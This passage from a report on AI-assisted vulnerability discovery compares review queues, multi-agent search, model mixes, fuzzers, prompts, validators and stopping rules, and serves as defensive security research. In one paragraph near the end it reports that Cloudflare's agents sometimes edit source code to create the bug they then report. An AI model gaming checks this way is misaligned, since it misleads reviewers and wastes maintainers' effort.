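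Human reviewers face longer queues. In an update on its vulnerability program, Anthropic says far fewer candidates make it through each stage because checking and fixing them takes human effort. Over about a year, up to November 2, 2026, its models produced about 730 candidates a week, while outside firms reviewed about 120. At that average pace, the firms would need another five years to review the remaining candidates, even if the models stopped searching. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, though many of the reports may have been too recent for a fix.

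In a pilot for six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft tried sending fewer reports, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Fewer than one in twenty findings made it through, but that fraction doesn't measure precision because the process also removed duplicates.

The checking took a lot of work. According to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), a GitHub team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out fixes. They spent about two days on each project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. Microsoft also used the system on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where 59 bug reports led to 38 merged fixes, according to *Lessons from 59 Linux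 Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026).

These rates, 56% and 64%, are far higher than the 12% on Anthropic's tally, but the comparison isn't fair. The programs differ in the age of their reports and the projects they cover, and 3,225 of Anthropic's reports went to maintainers without review by an outside firm.

According to 商傳媒, an ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organizers that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. At that rate, 2,000 unfiltered findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read and understand, and fixing any flaws would take additional time.

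## What helps when another copy does not?

Another copy of a searcher may add no validated finds because it repeats earlier work, has the same blind spots as the other copies, receives the same incomplete input, or adds reports to a queue that is already too long. Each alternative to adding a copy addresses only some of these causes.

| Instead of another copy | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
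|---|---|---|
| Divide the work, or let the agents communicate | Repeated work and unread files | The model's blind spots |
| Add a different model | Blind spots from one model's weights | Files and flaw types that the harness leaves out |
| Add a different method | Blind spots that language models share | Flaws that neither method can recognize |
| Improve the harness | Missing files, rules and background | The model's blind spots |
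| Improve the validator | Unchecked reports, and real flaws that fail validation | Flaws that nobody has reported |

### Forty-five agents and a forum

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 45 agents that could talk to each other. Each had its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum, and the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. The comparison was Anthropic's standard method, in which agents work alone on places chosen in advance.

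With Claude Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Most of this gap arose because the group used more tokens and searched more places. It found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens. About half of its finds were outside the places where the separate agents had to look, which leaves about 32 to compare with their 21. With so few finds, this is weak evidence of a difference, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per find within those places.

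Even that difference might not come from communication. The agents with the forum could also choose where to search. They built their own tools, specialized in particular types of vulnerability, and reviewed each other's work. To isolate the effect of communication, Anthropic could give another 45 agents the same freedom, token budget and arbiter, but no forum.

The two methods had only 12 finds in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary, but the separate agents added only nine finds to the group's 266. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities both methods missed. The group found 12 of the separate agents' 21 vulnerabilities, or 57%. If it found the same share of all vulnerabilities in the assigned places, its roughly 133 finds there imply a total of about 230, of which the two methods together had found about 142. The total would be higher if the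 same flaws tended to be easy for both methods to find.

Communication can also make a group worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while the facts that each agent alone knew pointed to the right one. Groups using the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Similarly, an agent that notices a missing check in a code audit might defer to other agents that have agreed the code is safe.

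A control program can divide the work without the agents discussing it. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a program that does this across 128 code repositories. It creates new tasks for combinations of code area and attack type that earlier agents barely covered, and repeats this until the new tasks stop producing findings. Each extra pass costs about half as much as the first hunt, but Cloudflare doesn't give the number of finds per pass, so it's unknown whether each find costs less.

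Dividing the work can bring only a limited gain. In the box model, a large group that doesn't coordinate takes two to four times as long as one that does, and almost no longer when each look usually misses.

### Cheap models in a mix

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 language models on 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, running each model ten times on each vulnerability, for 25,000 runs. The strongest model would find 26.7 of the 50 on average in one pass. Repeating its scans until it had at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more would cost $41, while a portfolio of cheap models could reach the same target for less than $1.

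The benchmark favors repetition and mixing because it includes only vulnerabilities that models sometimes find and sometimes miss. Real targets also contain flaws that every run finds and flaws that no run finds, and extra searchers don't help with either kind. In 22 of David and Gervais's 40 cases, all 15 runs had the same outcome.

Part of the saving may also come from price alone. On CWE-bench, four attempts by the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with no other model mixed in, did better than one by GPT-6 Astra. Measuring how much variety contributes would require comparing the portfolio with repeated runs of the best cheap model.

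Some statistical evidence supports variety. *Silent Failures* fits a model that predicts how often each language model should find each vulnerability, and the results vary more than they would if runs were independent with those probabilities. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities that AI systems originally discovered, also finds that repeated passes are more correlated than a simple binomial model allows.

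If a vulnerability has a predicted detection probability of 0.5, ten independent runs would all miss it 0.1% of the time. With the extra variation in *Silent Failures* (κ = 6.8, if κ has its usual meaning in such models), all ten would miss it 1.8% of the time. One plausible reason is that a model can be unusually bad at finding a particular flaw. Its reruns would have the same weakness, while another model might not.

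A different model isn't always better than another copy. Wu and colleagues combined the lists of locations from ten runs of gpt-5-mini on Pillow. No list from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna added more than four locations to the combined list, while an eleventh run of gpt-5-mini would have added about 5.5. A model from another company, or a harness that selected other candidates, might have added more.

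The price of scanning can also mislead, because someone has to check the reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde give the scanning cost and the false-report rate for each of their 24 configurations. Adding an assumed $10 to check each report changes which models look cheap:

| Model | Scanning cost per confirmed flaw | False reports | Cost per confirmed flaw with $10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.10 | 30.1% | $14.41 |
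| GPT-5.5 | $1.25 | 6.5% | $11.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.11 | 10.6% | $11.30 |

Scanning with GPT-5.5 costs more than twelve times as much per confirmed flaw as scanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but GPT-5.5 is cheaper overall once each check costs more than about $3.20. A mix of very cheap models therefore makes most sense when a program can do the checking.

### A fuzzer beside the agents

Different language models may share blind spots, but a fuzzer works quite differently. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, compares the two approaches on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Google's AI system BigSleep reviews new V8 code once a day and writes test cases for the bugs it finds, while the fuzzer Fuzzilli runs continuously. The comparison covers April to September 2026.

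| What Groß counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labeled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

A vulnerability counts as actionable if it led to at least one fix and was neither a duplicate nor intended behavior. The tool with the highest count changes twice as the criteria get stricter. BigSleep's first total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's 178 includes duplicates that the tracking system failed to match because the crashes looked slightly different.

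Groß puts the overlap at 25% based on the bug tracker, but says this method tends to underestimate it. One likely reason is that when one tool finds a flaw and engineers fix it, the other can no longer report it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%.

The difference matters when deciding whether to run both tools. If the 25% is a share of the combined list, the tools had about 16 vulnerabilities in common, and Fuzzilli added 21 to BigSleep's 45. If the overlap were 60% of the combined list, Fuzzilli would have added only about six. Groß recommends using both methods but gives no cost per find, because nobody has tuned either system for cost. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Fuzzilli adds more per dollar than extra BigSleep runs would.

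Fuzzers also reach a point where more processor time doesn't help. Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. For *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, the team ran Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, on 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 projects. Jazzer triggered eight of them with three processor cores and 12 hours per target, and again triggered eight with 50 cores and 24 hours. The second run had 33 times as much processor time, or about five doublings, and in Böhme and Falk's data each doubling usually added something.

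Team Atlanta traced the failures to two obstacles. In the larger run, Jazzer never reached the vulnerable operation in 46% of the cases, and in another 39% it reached the operation but didn't trigger the flaw. Many of these flaws require an input with a precise structure, which random changes are very unlikely to produce. On half the targets, Jazzer had reached 95% of the code it would ever reach within 15 minutes.

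The team then built Gondar, which combines Jazzer with language-model agents. One agent reads the code and writes inputs that should reach a suspicious operation, and another tries to trigger the flaw there. They exchange inputs with Jazzer, which rapidly makes small changes to inputs that nearly work. The best version triggered 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities, including seven that neither the agents nor Jazzer found alone. A version with GLM-5, an open model, triggered 35 for $392, while the large Jazzer run cost $3,264. Without the agent that writes inputs to reach suspicious code, the number of vulnerabilities reached fell from 42 to 29, the same number that Jazzer reached with 50 cores. Team Atlanta designed both Gondar and the benchmark, and planted 15 of the vulnerabilities itself, so Gondar's advantage could be smaller on other programs.

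A second method helps only if it can detect flaws that the first one misses. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule about how it should behave but rarely causes the crashes that fuzzers detect. Agents that reviewed the code found 11 of 21 past logic bugs, while fuzzing with the help of a language model found none, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

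Formal verification is even less like searching, because it aims to prove that a program has some property for every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Unlike a failed search, a proof rules out any flaw that would violate the property it covers, though other kinds of flaws may remain.

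### Better instructions, better checks

In a blind test, Claude Mythos 5 agents found the 11 logic bugs by reviewing only the source code. When the researchers also supplied the rule that the code should obey, the agents found 20, Pogorelec reports. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found only 15 in the blind test. Both tests with Mythos 5 allowed three runs per bug, so extra runs don't explain the improvement. But the researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so supplying that rule gave away part of the answer. In a real audit, developers could write down many rules without knowing which ones the code breaks, and the gain would probably be smaller.

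Galea Curmi and Wilde tested a more limited form of help, a longer prompt. Their minimal prompt is a few sentences long and contains only a request to find security vulnerabilities. The longer one adds a list of about 27 types of flaw, a guide to severity and advice on avoiding false reports.

| Model | Confirmed flaws per run, minimal prompt | Confirmed flaws per run, longer prompt | Cost per run, minimal prompt | Cost per run, longer prompt |
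|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | $99.70 | $108.20 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | $6.40 | $19.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | $13.30 | $70.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | $0.12 | $0.22 |

With the longer prompt, GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many flaws, but each run cost over five times as much. A fair comparison is with five runs of the minimal prompt, which would cost about $67 in total. If reruns added to GLM-5.1's list as quickly as they did to gpt-5-mini's on Pillow, those five runs would find about 47 flaws, so the longer prompt still looks better. However, it produced a higher share of false reports, 28.4% compared with 13.3%. GPT-5.5 gained little from the longer prompt, and the gain may be due to chance, since one model's results can differ by a third from run to run.

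More background information can also reduce the number of flaws a model finds. When the researchers added a map of how the program's functions call one another to the longer prompt, only Gemma-4-31B found more flaws. GLM-5.1's finds fell from 71.5 to 42.0 per run. An auditor should therefore test a new harness on the model that will use it.

A better validator helps with every report already on the list, while a new searcher adds only a few more. After ten runs on Pillow, an eleventh would add about 5.5 locations to the list of 243, or 2.3%. If the new reports were as reliable as the old ones, raising the share of real flaws that the validator confirms from 50% to just over 51% would yield as many additional confirmed flaws. The improvement would also help in later audits. Improving the validator is therefore the best choice when many reports are waiting or when real flaws fail validation,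 as on the four C programs in David and Gervais's experiment. It adds little when the validator already checks every report and confirms nearly all the real flaws.

Cloudflare combines several such measures. Its agents sometimes edit the source code to make their demonstration of a bug work, then report the bug they created. The harness therefore requires a test that works on the unmodified code. Ordinary software checks that the files named in the report exist, and an agent that can't file findings of its own tries to disprove the claim. A different model then reviews the surviving reports again.

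Cloudflare says that better background information from the first stage of the harness cut the share of findings rejected in validation from 40% to 11%. The share it considers highly reliable rose from 35% to 58%, so the same number of raw findings now yields about two thirds more findings in that group. On Pillow, it took about seven runs to make the list two thirds longer than it was after one run, and the extra reports were unconfirmed. Cloudflare changes its system constantly and didn't run a controlled test, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

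Duplicates remained a problem after validation. Cloudflare's shared pool held 13,841 findings from its main harness and another one, and 5,442 of them (39%) were duplicates. After removing these and another 1,154 that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong project, Cloudflare had 7,245 for its engineers to act on. With that many duplicates, adding another searcher also adds the work of recognizing findings that are already on the list.

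### When to stop

An auditor can decide whether to add a searcher by comparing what its new reports are likely to be worth with what they will cost. Another run is worthwhile while

expected new reports × share that are real × chance of confirming a real one × value of a confirmed find > cost of the run + cost of checking the new reports.

Two of these numbers come from the ten Pillow scans. A run costs about $161, and by the Good–Turing estimate, an eleventh would bring 5.5 new reports. The example assumes that checking a report costs $60, the validator confirms half of the real flaws, and a confirmed find is worth $1,000. The validator then confirms 30% of the new reports if 60% of them are real, and 3% if only 6% are. Both rates are realistic, since the share of tested reports with runtime evidence in Wu and colleagues' larger audit was 31% for FreeBSD and 2% for ImageMagick.

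| | 30% confirmed | 3% confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected new reports | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Expected confirmed finds | 1.65 | 0.165 |
| Value of those finds | $1,650 | $165 |
| Cost of the run and checks | $491 | $491 |
| Net result | +$1,159 | −$326 |
| Cost per confirmed find | $298 | $2,976 |

At the lower rate, even a free run would lose money, because each report costs $60 to check and is worth only $30 on average. A cheaper searcher wouldn't change that, but cheaper checks or more accurate reports could.

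At the higher rate, each new report is worth $300 and costs $60 to check, so it contributes $240 towards the $161 cost of a run. A run therefore pays for itself if it brings at least 0.67 new reports. The Chao2-based projection for Pillow falls below that level after about 33 runs, and the logarithmic pattern after about 75. Because these forecasts are so far apart, it's better to update the estimate after every run than to fix the number of runs in advance.

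The share of real flaws should be the share among the *new* reports, which may be lower than in the whole list. An auditor can estimate it by checking a random sample of the singletons from recent runs. The value per find is lower for a team that has no time to fix the flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) include prioritizing and fixing flaws in the economics of vulnerability discovery, alongside finding and proving them. The last flaws found may also be worth more or less than the first.

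The same calculation can compare different purchases. At the 30% rate, a run of GPT-5.6 Luna after the ten gpt-5-mini runs would add at most four new reports and cost $71, for a net gain of at most $889. Another gpt-5-mini run has an expected gain of $1,159, so the extra copy is the better purchase in this case.

The estimate of new reports doesn't account for blind spots, because it is based only on flaws that the searcher has already reported at least once. The 16 known Pillow vulnerabilities that never reached the model contributed nothing to the 5.5, and the estimate would have been the same with 1,600 of them. When another run is no longer worthwhile, the auditor has a reason to stop adding copies of that searcher, but no evidence that the code is safe.

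A run with no findings may not mean that the searcher has found all it can. Cloudflare found that a service error can arrive as ordinary text, making a failed task look completed, so its harness repeats any search task that ends with no findings. To look for blind spots, an auditor can test the searchers on known flaws, as Wu and colleagues did, or use the next copy's budget for one trial run with a different model, harness or method.
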